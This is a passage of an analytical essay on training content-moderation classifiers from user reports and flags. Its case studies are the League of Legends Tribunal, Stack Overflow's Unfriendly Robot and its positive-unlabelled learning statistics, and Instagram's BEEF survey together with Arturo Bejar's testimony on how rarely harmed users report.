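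The table gives results as AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. For the verdicts, it is the probability that a randomly chosen punished case scores higher than a randomly chosen pardoned one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. "Clear" pardons and punishments are those Riot labelled as decided by an overwhelming majority.

| Inputs | All verdicts | Clear pardons | Clear punishments |
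|---|---|---|---|
| Match statistics | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Reports | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Chat | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Models trained only on clear verdicts ranked cases best, even when tested on close cases. This is a good reason to record how the jurors split as well as what they decided. A model trained on North American cases recognised clear pardons in Western Europe about as well as in North America, though it was worse at predicting European verdicts in general.

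The 28 inputs drawn from player reports predicted verdicts as well as 364 match statistics did. But the jurors had read those reports and may have deferred to them, so this result doesn't show that reports are a good guide to abuse. Similarly, flags on Yahoo Answers may have caused some of the suspensions that researchers used to test the flags.

Requests for reports make this worse. The number of reports from opponents predicted clear punishments for intentional feeding better than the number from teammates did, and reports from opponents were much more common when someone had typed "report" in the chat. A model trained on such verdicts could rate one player as more toxic than another because somebody had asked others to report him.

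Blackburn and Kwak argue that their model could replace the jury with no real loss of accuracy. They cite a Riot designer who said that the Tribunal agreed with the company's own staff about 80% of the time, and they treat their model's AUC of 0.80 as comparable. But AUC isn't the percentage of decisions that are right, and punishing every accused player would have matched the jury in about 84% of cases. They also tested the model against the jurors' decisions, not the staff's. A model that agreed with the jurors 80% of the time could agree with the staff only 60% of the time, if it disagreed with the jurors only in cases where they agreed with the staff.

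The more limited proposal, to let software pick out the clear cases and leave the rest to people, is easier to defend. It would have saved reviewers a lot of work, since they cast 47 million votes in the first year.

Riot took the Tribunal offline in early 2014, saying it was "upgrading" the system, according to Kotaku's *League Of Legends Is Bringing Back An Old System To Deal With Jerks* (2015). It later tested a replacement that punished verbal harassment within 15 minutes of a match ending, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *League Of Legends Testing Super-Fast Justice-O-Tron* described. Riot eventually said the Tribunal would not return soon, because it was extremely slow and an automated system now did its job, according to Dot Esports' *The League of Legends Tribunal won’t be returning “any time soon”*.

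### Players nobody reported

Software that checks every player's chat can find offenders whom nobody reported. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany built such a model, ToxBuster, for the games company Ubisoft (*Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, 2023). They trained it on chat lines labelled by paid readers, then compared its results with a week of player reports from the shooting game Rainbow Six Siege.

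About 5.5% of players had been reported for their chat. With its threshold set for 90% precision, ToxBuster picked out 82% of these players and 26% of those who had not been reported for chat. Because the second group was much larger, about 85% of the players it picked out had no chat report. At the strictest setting, 99.9% precision, about 71% still had none.

Two things inflate these numbers. The game accepted only one reason per report, so a player who sabotaged a match and also insulted people would often appear under sabotage. Only about half of the players picked out at the 90% setting had no reports of any kind. The 90% precision also applies to chat, not to players, so the model has more chances to make a mistake about someone who types a lot.

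What the model classifies as toxic also matters. At the 90% setting, it detected 67% of spam but only 14% of hate and harassment, so many of the unreported players may have been flooding the chat with nonsense, which others could reasonably ignore.

For comparison, Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, said in January 2024 that "only one in five users reported" the disruptive behaviour its voice chat moderation had found, according to GamesBeat's *Activision updates code of conduct to fight toxicity in Modern Warfare III*. This could mean that one in five incidents drew a report, so 80% went unreported. It could also mean that one in five witnesses reported, in which case about 67% of incidents would have drawn at least one report if each had five witnesses acting independently.

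Reports did help predict the toxicity that the voice software detected. Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, analysed 207 million observations from Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, each of one player in one match. Each additional report against a player in the previous 24 hours raised the odds of detected toxicity by about 29%, with skill and other factors held constant. This is better evidence that reports track abuse than the Tribunal's verdicts are, because the software judged the players' speech rather than the complaints. But playing alongside a friend was a much stronger predictor, multiplying the odds by nearly five. Reports that a player had filed against others also predicted toxicity slightly, perhaps because people who encounter abuse become abusive themselves.

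### Revenge, duty and distrust

Kou and Gui (2021), in *Flag and flaggability in automated moderation*, studied how League of Legends players use the report button. They found that players distrusted it but used it for their own purposes, so what they reported differed markedly from what the button was meant for. Zhang and colleagues cite the study for one such use, reporting teammates for poor performance.

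Spite is only one motive for reporting. In *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026) surveyed 98 people who had used games' reporting systems and interviewed 19 players. On a scale from 1 to 5, survey respondents rated making the game better for everyone at an average of 4.6 as a motive, and personal satisfaction or closure at 3.1. Most interviewees described a mixture of public spirit and revenge. One woman reported sexist comments so that the next girl to play would not have to hear them. Another player said, "Sometimes I used to report people for fun, if I lost or something".

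All the interviewees believed that punishment depended on how many people reported a player, a belief that gives anyone with a grievance a reason to recruit others to report. Their trust in the system depended on the developer's reputation, whether the game seemed to be getting less toxic, and whether they heard back. Some took silence to mean the company had ignored them.

It is less clear whether distrust stops people from reporting. Survey respondents were only mildly satisfied with the outcomes of their reports, at 3.4 out of 5, but they agreed more strongly, at an average of 3.9, that they were motivated to keep reporting despite disappointing outcomes. Reporting takes a few clicks, and several interviewees enjoyed it regardless of the outcome. However, the study recruited people with experience of reporting, so it would have missed anyone who never reported out of distrust.

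Some companies have begun to tell players more about their reports. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) promised an immediate confirmation of each report and, after review, a second notice that the company had processed it according to its internal policies. A player Yin and colleagues interviewed had already complained about notices that left out the punishment, calling them "a very placebo type of thing".

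## Stack Overflow: a classifier trained on flagged comments

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer technical questions. Readers can leave short comments under any question or answer, and some are rude or condescending. In 2018 the company began building a classifier to find these comments. It learned from users' flags, unlike Ubisoft's chat model, which learned from lines that paid readers had labelled. *The Unfriendly Robot*, by the developers Punyon and Montrose, describes how they built the classifier and gives enough figures for others to check how well it worked.

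### Two estimates of unfriendliness

Since April 2009, Stack Overflow users with at least 15 points of reputation have been able to flag comments. A moderator either upholds the flag and removes the comment, or declines the flag. Until mid-2018, the only suitable flag for an unfriendly comment was "offensive". Over several years of records, users flagged 114,577 of 83.6 million comments this way, or 0.137%. Counting only the flags that moderators upheld, Punyon and Montrose estimate that 0.105% of comments were unfriendly.

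People who read through comments found far more unwelcoming ones than users had flagged. Complaints about the site's tone were old, and Stack Overflow (2012) had noted that anyone could cherry-pick examples to make the community look friendly or fierce. So in 2018 the company asked its staff to rate comments as fine, unwelcoming or abusive. According to Stack Overflow's *Welcome Wagon*, 57 employees made 13,742 ratings of 3,992 comments, and the median employee rated 6.5% of them unwelcoming. Typical examples, which the company assembled from real comments, included "Do not clutter the namespace. Then get back to us."

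Later that year the company extended the exercise to moderators, registered users from its research list, and people who had offered to help make the site more welcoming. These 525 raters made 253,807 ratings of 40,358 comments. Stack Overflow gives their median as 3.5%, which is 33 times the estimate from flags.

### Explaining the gap

Punyon and Montrose list several reasons to expect some difference. The raters had instructions to look for unfriendliness, whereas people using the site are busy with a programming problem. The raters also saw only the text of a comment thread, without the question and answers around it, and a remark that is fair in reply to a careless question can look harsh on its own. Finally, the raters were different people from the users who flag. But the developers thought a factor of 33 was too large for these reasons to explain, and they suspected that users failed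 to flag most unfriendly comments.

Another likely reason is that the flaggers and the raters were answering different questions. A user who finds a comment condescending may not think it deserves a flag called "offensive". By majority vote, the company's employees rated only 0.3% of comments as abusive, but 7.4% as unwelcoming. The figure for abuse is only three times the estimate from flags, though it is based on about 12 comments.

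A change to the site's menu provides a rough test of this explanation. In August 2018 the company added a separate flag for comments that are "unfriendly or unkind", which a Stack Overflow help page describes as rude or condescending. In the summer of 2019, moderators upheld users' flags for unfriendliness on 0.17% of comments, which is higher than 0.105% but still only about a twentieth of the raters' 3.5%. The wording of the old flag therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, although some users may not have noticed the new option.

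None of this makes 3.5% the true figure, because the raters disagreed about which comments were unfriendly. Four of the 57 employees found nothing unwelcoming, while three put the share above one in five. The company measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

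Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Social scientists look for about 0.8, and the employees' alpha was 0.39. If two employees each call 7% of comments unwelcoming, they would disagree on 13% of comments by chance alone. At an alpha of 0.39, they disagree on about 8%, and when one calls a comment unwelcoming, the other agrees only about 43% of the time.

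With so much disagreement, very different levels of unfriendliness could produce the same median. Suppose 1% of comments are unfriendly. A rater who spots 80% of them but also objects to 2.7% of the harmless ones will call 3.5% of comments unfriendly. If 6% are unfriendly, a rater who spots half of them and objects to 0.5% of the harmless ones will also call 3.5% unfriendly.

It also isn't obvious whose standard should count. Employees found the most unfriendliness, followed by moderators and then registered users. People who had volunteered to make the site more welcoming found the least, which is surprising if raters tend to find what they look for. Stack Overflow suggests that people who are more invested in the site are more sensitive to its problems, but high-reputation users, who are also heavily invested, rated comments about as harshly as low-reputation users. Employees also agreed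 with one another more than members of the other groups did, so perhaps they shared an idea of what the project was meant to find.

Things other than rude comments also drove people away, and even a perfect count of those comments would have missed them. In a post on inclusivity, Stack Overflow (2019) reported that people still felt targeted where there were no unfriendly comments, and it attributed this to its own design of the process for asking and closing questions.

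### Training on flags

The company first tried to buy a classifier. Some deals failed over data sharing, and some vendors turned out to identify troublesome users rather than troublesome text. Punyon and Montrose then built their own with ULMFiT, a method other researchers published in May 2018 for training text classifiers on relatively few labels.

ULMFiT starts with a language model, which has learned the patterns of English by predicting words in Wikipedia text. The developers first trained it further on a few hundred thousand random, unlabeled comments from the site so that it would learn how programmers write to each other. They then trained it to sort comments into two classes. Every comment that a user had flagged as offensive went into the "Unfriendly" class, and an equal number of random comments went into the "NotUnfriendly" class.

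The developers tested the model on a validation set of comments held back from training. Its AUC was 0.93, meaning it scored a flagged comment above a random one 93% of the time. They then picked the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. At that threshold, the model classified 85% of comments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the developers looked at the model's apparent mistakes, they found that the labels were often wrong. Some random comments with high scores were plainly unfriendly, but nobody had flagged them. Some flagged comments with low scores were innocuous, including ones that said "Thank you".

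A model's scores can differ from its training labels in this way when most similar comments are labeled correctly. A thank-you flagged by mistake resembles thousands that nobody flagged, so the model gives it a low score. It gives a high score to an insult that everyone overlooked, because users flagged many similar ones. The developers were describing an impression from browsing the results, though, and did not report how many labels the model had corrected.

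If users regularly flag some kind of harmless comment, the errors are no longer exceptions and the model will learn them. There is evidence that this happened. The developers counted every flagged comment as unfriendly, even if a moderator had declined the flag. From the site's overall figures, moderators had declined about 23% of these flags. Suppose the validation set had the same mix, and the comments with declined flags looked just like ordinary ones. A perfect model would then rank a flagged comment above a random one every time for the other 77%, but only half the time for these. Its AUC could be at most

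0.77 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.885

The actual model reached 0.93, so it must have recognised many of the comments that users had flagged and moderators had left up. Some of these may have been unfriendly comments that the moderators tolerated. But a model that recognises comments whose flags were declined will also propose flags that moderators decline. Training only on upheld flags would probably have reduced this problem, and the company already had the moderators' decisions.

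### The robot at work

The developers connected the model to the site so that it scored every new comment and proposed flags to the moderators, who made the final decision. An accuracy of 85% on an evenly split test set would have been too low for this use, because a model that wrongly flagged 15% of harmless comments would have given moderators about 250,000 false flags in the first nine weeks. The company's community team therefore watched the flags for several weeks before launch, and the developers used the results to adjust the threshold.

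The first version of the Unfriendly Robot ran from 11 July to 13 September 2019, and a retrained version then replaced it. The figures for the retrained version cover about five months, assuming people kept commenting at the same pace.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 1,715,693 | 4,251,723 |
| Robot flags | 15,564 | 35,341 |
| Robot flags upheld | 6,833 (43.9%) | 25,695 (72.7%) |
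| Human flags | 4,870 | 11,810 |
| Human flags upheld | 2,942 (60.4%) | 7,523 (63.7%) |
| Robot rating | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| Detection factor | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The last two rows are measures that Punyon and Montrose devised. The robot rating compares the precision of the robot's flags with that of human flags:

robot rating = share of robot flags upheld / share of human flags upheld

For the second version this is 72.7 / 63.7 = 1.14, so moderators upheld its flags 14% more often than they upheld users' flags. The detection factor compares all upheld flags with those that came from people:

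detection factor = (upheld robot flags + upheld human flags) / upheld human flags

This is (25,695 + 7,523) / 7,523 = 4.4, which the developers take to mean that moderators removed 4.4 times as many comments as they would have through human flags alone. That could be an overestimate, because if the robot flags a comment within seconds and a moderator removes it, users who would have flagged it can't. But the robot doesn't seem to have replaced many human flags, since the share of comments with an upheld human flag was 0.17% under the first version and 0.18% under the second.

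These results are good evidence that users had been underflagging. Moderators removed more than 25,000 comments that the second version identified, and that version was trained on earlier flags. Users had evidently flagged some comments of these kinds but left many similar ones alone. This evidence doesn't depend on the raters' figure of 3.5%.

Punyon and Montrose acknowledge that moderators accepted some robot flags because the comment deserved removal for another reason, such as being off topic, so an accepted flag does not always mean that the comment was unfriendly. People and the robot together identified 0.78% of comments as unfriendly, 7.4 times the historical figure, but the developers decline to call this the true rate because the robot still misses some.

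If the raters' median were right, 0.78% would be only 22% of the unfriendly comments on the site. The developers could have examined this by running the robot on the 40,358 comments that people had already rated and checking what share it flagged of those that most raters disliked. They don't report doing so. The moderators' decisions can't replace such a test, because those decisions cover only comments that a person or the robot had flagged.

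### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

A flag was at least some evidence that a comment was unfriendly, but the absence of a flag was very little evidence that it was friendly. Statisticians call training on such labels learning from positive and unlabelled data. The developers treated the unlabelled comments as negative, a standard approach according to *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017).

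*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) explains why this can work. Applied to flags, its two assumptions are that nobody flags a harmless comment and that every unfriendly comment has the same probability c of being flagged, whatever it contains. Elkan and Noto call the second assumption "selected completely at random".

With e0 set to 0 and e1 set to c, the formula for flagging propensity becomes

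P(flag|x) = c · P(unfriendly|x)

and dividing by c gives

P(unfriendly|x) = P(flag|x) / c

A model trained to predict flags therefore scores every comment at its true probability of being unfriendly multiplied by the same constant, so the ranking of the comments does not change.

If 3.5% of Stack Overflow's comments were unfriendly and 0.105% had upheld flags, c, the share of unfriendly comments with upheld flags, would be 0.105 / 3.5 = 0.03. A comment with a 1.5% chance of drawing an upheld flag would have a 50% chance of being unfriendly, and the most blatant insult would have only a 3% chance of drawing one. A developer who mistook these flag probabilities for probabilities of unfriendliness would conclude that no comment on the site was likely to be unfriendly.

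The value of c is usually unknown, so Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the model's scores over labelled examples that it hasn't trained on. If those examples are certainly positive, each should score exactly c. In a simulation, 20 labelled examples gave an estimate of 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2.

The method needs comments whose text leaves no doubt about whether they are unfriendly, but comments are often ambiguous. If a typical flagged comment is only 60% likely to be unfriendly based on its text, flagged comments will score 0.6 × c on average. With a true c of 0.03, the developer would estimate 0.018 and conclude that 5.8% of comments were unfriendly instead of the true 3.5%.

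Elkan and Noto also tested their approach on a real problem, finding records of a certain type of protein in a large database. They had 2,453 labelled records and 4,906 unlabelled ones, including 348 hidden positives they had identified by hand. A model trained on the incomplete labels had an AUC of 0.990, against 0.991 for one trained on the correct labels. This problem was much easier than Stack Overflow's because the labels covered 88% of the positives rather than 3%, and because biologists presumably agree more about which proteins are of that type than programmers do about which comments are condescending.

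The robot's training set differed in another way, because half of its comments were flagged ones and the other half a separate random sample. Under the same assumptions, a score from such a model is related to unfriendliness by

score / (1 − score) = P(unfriendly|x) / P(unfriendly)

where P(unfriendly) is the share of all comments that are unfriendly. If that share is 3.5%, a comment that scores 0.5 has only a 3.5% chance of being unfriendly, the same as a comment picked at random. A comment with a 70% chance would score about 0.95. The ranking is still correct, but a cutoff of 0.5 would be far too low, which is another reason the developers needed the community team's results to set the threshold.

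Hidden positives also distort the validation results. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* explains how to correct measures such as the AUC when the share of positives among the unlabelled examples is known. If 3.5% of the random comments were unfriendly and every flag was right, the robot's AUC of 0.93 would mean a true AUC of about 0.95. Correcting for 23% mistaken flags as well, assuming they fell on ordinary-looking comments, would give an impossible AUC above 1, which again suggests that the mistaken flags followed a pattern the model could learn.

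### When insults draw more flags than condescension

Stack Overflow's flags did not meet the assumption that every unfriendly comment is equally likely to be flagged. Punyon and Montrose write that users soon flag hate speech and bigotry, while subtler unfriendliness often stays up. A c of 0.03 can therefore only be an average over unfriendly comments with different chances of being flagged.

Suppose 10% of unfriendly comments are blunt insults, of which users flag 21%, and 90% are condescending, of which users flag 1%. The average is still 3%. A comment with a swear word that could be a joke between colleagues might have a 20% chance of being a blunt insult and otherwise be harmless. Its chance of a flag is 0.20 × 0.21, or 4.2%. A second comment tells a beginner to learn how to use a debugger before wasting people's time, and is 95% likely to be condescending. Its chance of a flag is 0.95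 × 0.01, or just under 1%. The model therefore ranks the first comment far above the second, even though the second is much more likely to be unfriendly, and dividing both scores by c does not correct the order.

One remedy is to estimate a separate flagging propensity for each kind of comment and weight each flagged example by one divided by its propensity. A flagged put-down would then count 100 times in training and a flagged insult about 5 times, which makes up for the put-downs that nobody flagged. But these propensities can't be estimated from the flags alone. Stack Overflow could have used its rating exercise to check how many of the comments rated unfriendly had also been flagged. At the median rate, the 40,358 rated comments would include about 1,400 unfriendly ones, and with a c of 0.03 only about 42 of those would have flags. That is enough to estimate a rough average propensity,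 but far too few to estimate separate ones for sarcasm, impatience and condescension.

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid estimating every propensity. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* criticises existing methods for either requiring these estimates or making overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a new assumption about how the labels arise. Any such method still has to assume something about the unfriendly comments that nobody flagged. Adding some of the rated comments to the training set might have been simpler for Stack Overflow, which had said in 2018 that it planned to use suitable parts of the ratings in its models.

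### What the robot could not find

Punyon and Montrose describe the robot as a way to find things that resemble what people have flagged before. They doubt that it can identify "truly novel modes of unfriendliness", so they asked users to keep flagging. This describes the robot's main weakness fairly but leaves out familiar kinds of unfriendliness that users have seldom flagged. Asking for more flags helps with a new insult, which may draw flags within days, but does little about condescension that regular users no longer notice.

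The limitation matters more when a company uses the robot to measure progress. Stack Overflow used it in experiments that showed different versions of a feature to different users. A form that guided people through writing a question was associated with 5% fewer comments and 20% fewer unfriendly ones, so the share of comments that were unfriendly fell by about 16%. The form may well have helped, since clearer questions give people fewer reasons to be rude. But if it had mainly turned blunt replies into politely condescending ones, a model that misses condescension could have produced the same figures.

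*How to fix Stack Overflow* (lunarwatcher, 2024), written by one of the site's 27 elected moderators, reports that the robot was still running in April 2024 but that about 95% of its flags that reached moderators were wrong. It had flagged comments such as "best answer ever" and "you deserve a hug !" as rude.

This is one person's estimate, and absurd flags are easier to remember than reasonable ones. Moderators may also have become stricter about what counted as a correct flag. The developers say moderators accepted some flags on comments that deserved removal for other reasons. The comments lunarwatcher quotes could also have been removed as noise under the site's rules, but moderators declined the flags because the comments weren't rude. Even so, stricter moderation alone can't easily explain a fall from 73% of flags upheld to about 5%.

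lunarwatcher blames changes in the way people comment. If unfriendly comments had become rarer, the robot's precision would have fallen even if it was as good as ever at telling comments apart. But this would have to be an enormous change. The second version made 9,646 wrong flags in its first five months or so. For that number to be 95% of the total, the right flags would have had to fall from 25,695 to about 500, a drop of 98%. It seems more likely that the harmless comments changed too, and that the model began to misread kinds of comment that had been rare in its training data.

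According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Adds New Features (Including AI Assist), Rethinks 'Look and Feel'*, users asked more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow at its peak in early 2014 and 3,862 in December 2025. A classifier trained on flags from the busy years would have learned from a community that had largely left by the end of 2025.

Volunteers have had more success with their own bots. Stack Overflow (2019) describes Heat Detector, which a group of users called SOBotics built to find rude comments, starting from a collection of examples they had requested from the company. This work also led to an automatic flag for users who post too many rude comments. Another of the group's bots, Natty, looks for posts in the answer section that don't answer the question. Moderators had upheld almost 17,000 of its automatic flags and declined five. Natty flags a post automatically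 only when its confidence is very high, but its task is also easier than finding rude comments, because people can usually agree on whether a post is an answer. lunarwatcher thinks several of the volunteers' bots now find unfriendly comments better than the company's robot does, but still considers the idea behind the robot good, because many users don't know when to flag.

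## Instagram: what users said in a survey and what they reported

In 2021, researchers at Instagram, which belongs to Meta, surveyed a random sample of users about their own bad experiences in the past week, whereas Stack Overflow's raters had judged comments addressed to other people. Arturo Bejar, a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, then compared the answers with how often people reported such experiences. He had run Facebook's safety and user-support tools from 2009 to 2015. By his figures, 99% of the people who had a bad experience did not report it.

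### The BEEF survey

The survey is named after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), a list of problems the researchers had gathered from every channel through which users complain. Instagram (2024) presents the results in slides that became public as a court exhibit.

Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, Instagram asked each person in the sample about five issues, picked at random from a list of 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. The second option makes the first more accurate, because without it people tend to mention an experience from last month when asked about last week. Meta's researchers explained this about an older survey in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a collection of files that Bejar annotated. Anyone who had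 experienced any of the five issues then answered further questions about one of them.

A survey of a random sample can include people who never report anything, so it avoids the main weakness of flags. But people can ignore a survey or abandon it halfway, and only 67.5% of respondents got as far as giving their age.

In the survey, 51.6% of respondents said that in the previous week they had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. The share was 54.1% among those aged 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 and 17, and 31.2% at 45 and over.

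Many of the 22 issues behind the 51.6% have nothing to do with harmful content. For example, Instagram asked whether people had seen too many ads, whether the app had frozen or crashed, and whether too few people had seen their posts. The researchers asked about the responsible account for only 12 of the issues, because the question made no sense for the others. Some of the 51.6% therefore had no post or account to flag.

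The figure also leaves out bad experiences, because nobody answered all 22 questions. If each issue had affected 13.5% of users, independently of the others, about 52% of people would have reported at least one issue when asked five questions, and about 96% when asked all 22. The same people often have several problems, so the 96% figure would be lower in practice. But the total still depends on how many questions each person gets, so the rates for single issues are more informative.

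Even those rates depend on the wording of the questions. Among users aged 22 to 26, 31.1% said they had seen someone bully another person in the past week, but the question's definition of bullying included insulting, disrespecting or excluding somebody.

### A correction to the teenagers' figures

On 5 October 2021, Bejar emailed the results for the youngest users to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Bejar wrote that 24.4% of those aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days. The research team later revised this figure to 13%.

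Bejar explains in his notes to the *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that the first figures were percentages of the teenagers who had at least one bad experience, not of all teenagers. Since 54.1% of the age group had one, 24.4% should become about 13.2% (0.244 × 0.541). The table applies the same correction to the other two figures in his email.

| Experience in the past week, ages 13 to 15 | First figure | Corrected figure |
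|---|---|---|
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | about 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | about 12% |

The slides support the corrected figures. In them, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys felt worse, and 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys were bullied, so each overall rate must lie between the girls' rate and the boys' rate. The slides fit less well with Bejar's account of how the mistake arose. He writes that Instagram asked people their age only if they had had a bad experience, but according to the slides it asked everyone.

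A lawsuit revealed two more rates for this age group. According to Rozen's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram*, 19% said they had seen unwanted nude images, and about 8% said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so. These figures also come from a 2021 survey, and its question about self-harm is worded the same as BEEF's.

### From 510,000 people to about 100 removals

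In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, Bejar repeated a comparison from his email. He said that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience in a week, that 1% of those people reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of a million users, that would mean 510,000 had a bad experience, 5,100 reported the content, and 102 got it taken down.

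| Group | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bad experience | 51% of 1,000,000 | 510,000 |
| Reported the content | 1% of 510,000 | 5,100 |
| Got the content removed | 2% of 5,100 | 102 |

The 51% clearly comes from the survey, but the source of the other two percentages is uncertain because Bejar doesn't give one in the email or the testimony. Instagram asked people what they had done after a bad experience. In their commentary, the researchers list blocking or muting the account as the most common response and closing Instagram as the second, but they give no rate for reporting.

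The 1% could be the share of respondents who remembered reporting something, or the number of reports Instagram received divided by an estimate of how many people had bad experiences. The second method could be inaccurate if, for example, one person filed ten reports or people reported things that BEEF didn't cover. Ofcom's survey found a much higher rate, with 10% of teenagers saying they had flagged the last potentially harmful content they saw, but it used a different question and covered many services.

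The 1% is therefore a rough estimate, but the true rate is very likely low. If half of the 510,000 people had complained only about ads, crashes and other things they could not have reported, the reporting rate among the rest would still be only 2%. Even at Ofcom's 10%, a developer working from reports would miss nine out of ten people.

Blocking was the most common response, but using blocks as labels instead of reports would leave the reason for each block unclear. Bejar points out that people block an annoying friend for a day as well as a predator, and that the platform can't tell the difference unless it asks. He recommends offering people an optional question about their reason.

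### Harm that breaks no rule

The low removal rate could mean that moderators were missing violations, but it could also mean that users were reporting content the rules allowed. Bejar testified that at Facebook before 2015, "well over 90%" of the issues people reported did not technically violate company policy. At Stack Overflow, by contrast, moderators upheld more than 60% of human flags for unfriendliness.

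In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content also looked benign to Facebook's staff. Slides that the company's partners at Yale University presented in 2013 give examples of posts that teenagers had reported as bullying. A 14-year-old girl had reported "He was crying today lol", which is easy to understand. A 16-year-old boy had reported "I got contacts. No more glasses." This may have referred to something at school or mocked someone the boy knew, but a moderator who saw only the post could not have known that.

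Many of the reports about content that broke no rules were probably trivial, though some were not. In late 2012, according to the Yale slides in the *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, users aged 13 and 14 complained about photos 721,670 times. In 71% of cases they wanted only to remove their name from the photo or report spam. In another 80,054 they wanted the photo taken down because they didn't like it, often because it was a bad picture. They said that the photo was harmful and might affect their reputation in only 18,642 cases, or 2.6%.

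Bejar's email describes a comment on his 16-year-old daughter's Instagram post about cars. Someone wrote, "Get back to the kitchen," which deeply upset her. Bejar considered the comment far from violating Meta's policies, so a moderator applying the rules as he understood them would have left it up.

"Not violating" is the right label for that comment when training a classifier to detect policy violations, but for a classifier that detects harm it is wrong and worse than no label, because it teaches the model that similar comments are safe. In the million-user example, a developer who trained on moderators' decisions would have about 100 positive examples and 5,000 negative ones. The negatives would include unflattering photos and arguments between friends, along with every reported remark that hurt someone without breaking the rules. Labeling all 5,100 reports as harmful would avoid marking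 those remarks as safe, but it would also teach the model that unflattering photos are harmful.

Asking users directly about harm produces more suitable labels, but some of them are still of little use to a model that sees only the content. Suppose one in 10,000 posts about new contact lenses hurts somebody. The model can at best give each of these posts a 0.0001 probability of harm, however many labels the developer collects, and removing all of them to stop one would be absurd. To identify the harmful post, the model would need information about the people involved. This is a good argument for Bejar's preferred remedy of helping the person who is upset instead of relying mainly on removal.

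Labels for harm also differ from labels for bad intent. When Facebook surveyed people whose posts others had reported, 90% described their intentions as positive or neutral, 6% said they had known the post might upset someone, and 4% said they had meant to provoke. Some of the 90% may have been making excuses, but a joke can hurt someone even if the person who made it meant no harm.

Bejar told Zuckerberg that Meta did not know how much of what users experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation violated its policies. He asked what would follow if policy enforcement covered only "a single digit percentage" of what was harming people. Meta's usual measure, prevalence, estimates how much violating content people see, so it could not answer this question. In his notes, Bejar also cites a Facebook study using 2018 data in which users rated borderline content just as harmful as content that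 broke the rules.

### A form in teenagers' own words

Facebook had tried to collect better information from teenagers by changing its reporting form. With the Yale researchers, Bejar's team held focus groups and found that the word "report" made teenagers think of authority and getting into trouble. The new form used "This post is a problem" instead of "report", and phrases such as "saying mean things to me" instead of "harassing me". Teenagers could say what emotion they felt and how strongly, and then saw suggestions for what to do next, such as sending a prewritten message to the person who had posted the content or to a trusted adult.

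Bejar testified that the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the form rose from 11% to 82%, even though the later version had more steps. He took this as evidence that teenagers will answer questions if they expect the answers to get them help.

The wording may explain only part of the rise from 11% to 82%. The 11% comes from a form for bullying and harassment, while the 82% comes from one that covered more kinds of problems. The Yale slides also describe a randomised comparison of an old form and a new one in late 2012, among 402,269 teenagers aged 13 and 14. Completion was 77% with the old form and 80% with the new one. The old form in that test may already have included earlier improvements, or the two sets of figures may count completion differently. Either way, the experiment's gain of three percentage points is better evidence about the redesign it tested than the 71-point difference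 between the other two figures.

The effect on reports to Facebook is also unclear. Among teenagers complaining about text posts, 8% sent the post to Facebook for review with the old form and 15% did with the new one. Bejar recalls that fewer reports needed review when his team added options such as saying that someone was being annoying. Both could be true of different versions of the form, but a platform that copied the idea could not count on having fewer reports to review.

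More natural categories did not guarantee accurate labels. In an early version, the researchers found that photos teenagers had reported as threatening included bad pictures, screenshots and spam. The questions about emotion seem to have been more useful. Of the teenagers who chose "said mean things", 36% said they were extremely angry, compared with 16% of those who chose "won't leave me alone". A developer could use such answers to decide which complaints human reviewers should read first.

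### Victims who do not report

A better form helps only if the victim knows that something is wrong and feels able to report it. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Levy and Robinson argue that children groomed by adults for sexual abuse often meet neither condition. Levy was technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was a technical director at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency.

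A groomer usually pretends to be another child and spends time winning the victim's trust. He may then persuade the child to send a sexual image, and use it to blackmail her into sending more extreme ones. Until the threats begin, the child may believe she is talking to a friend or a boyfriend. Afterwards she may be ashamed, or afraid of the abuser, the police or her family's reaction. When offenders exchange images with each other, the child in the images isn't part of the conversation, so she has no message to report.

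Levy and Robinson conclude that victims' reports would produce "highly biased data". The children who report are those mature enough to see the point of reporting and not under an offender's control. They also report at different stages, some after the first strange message and others after months of abuse. A model trained on these reports would have both biases. Its training data would contain few examples of patient grooming, much as the data for Stack Overflow's robot contained few examples of condescension. Yet the offenders who are best at deceiving children may also be the most dangerous.

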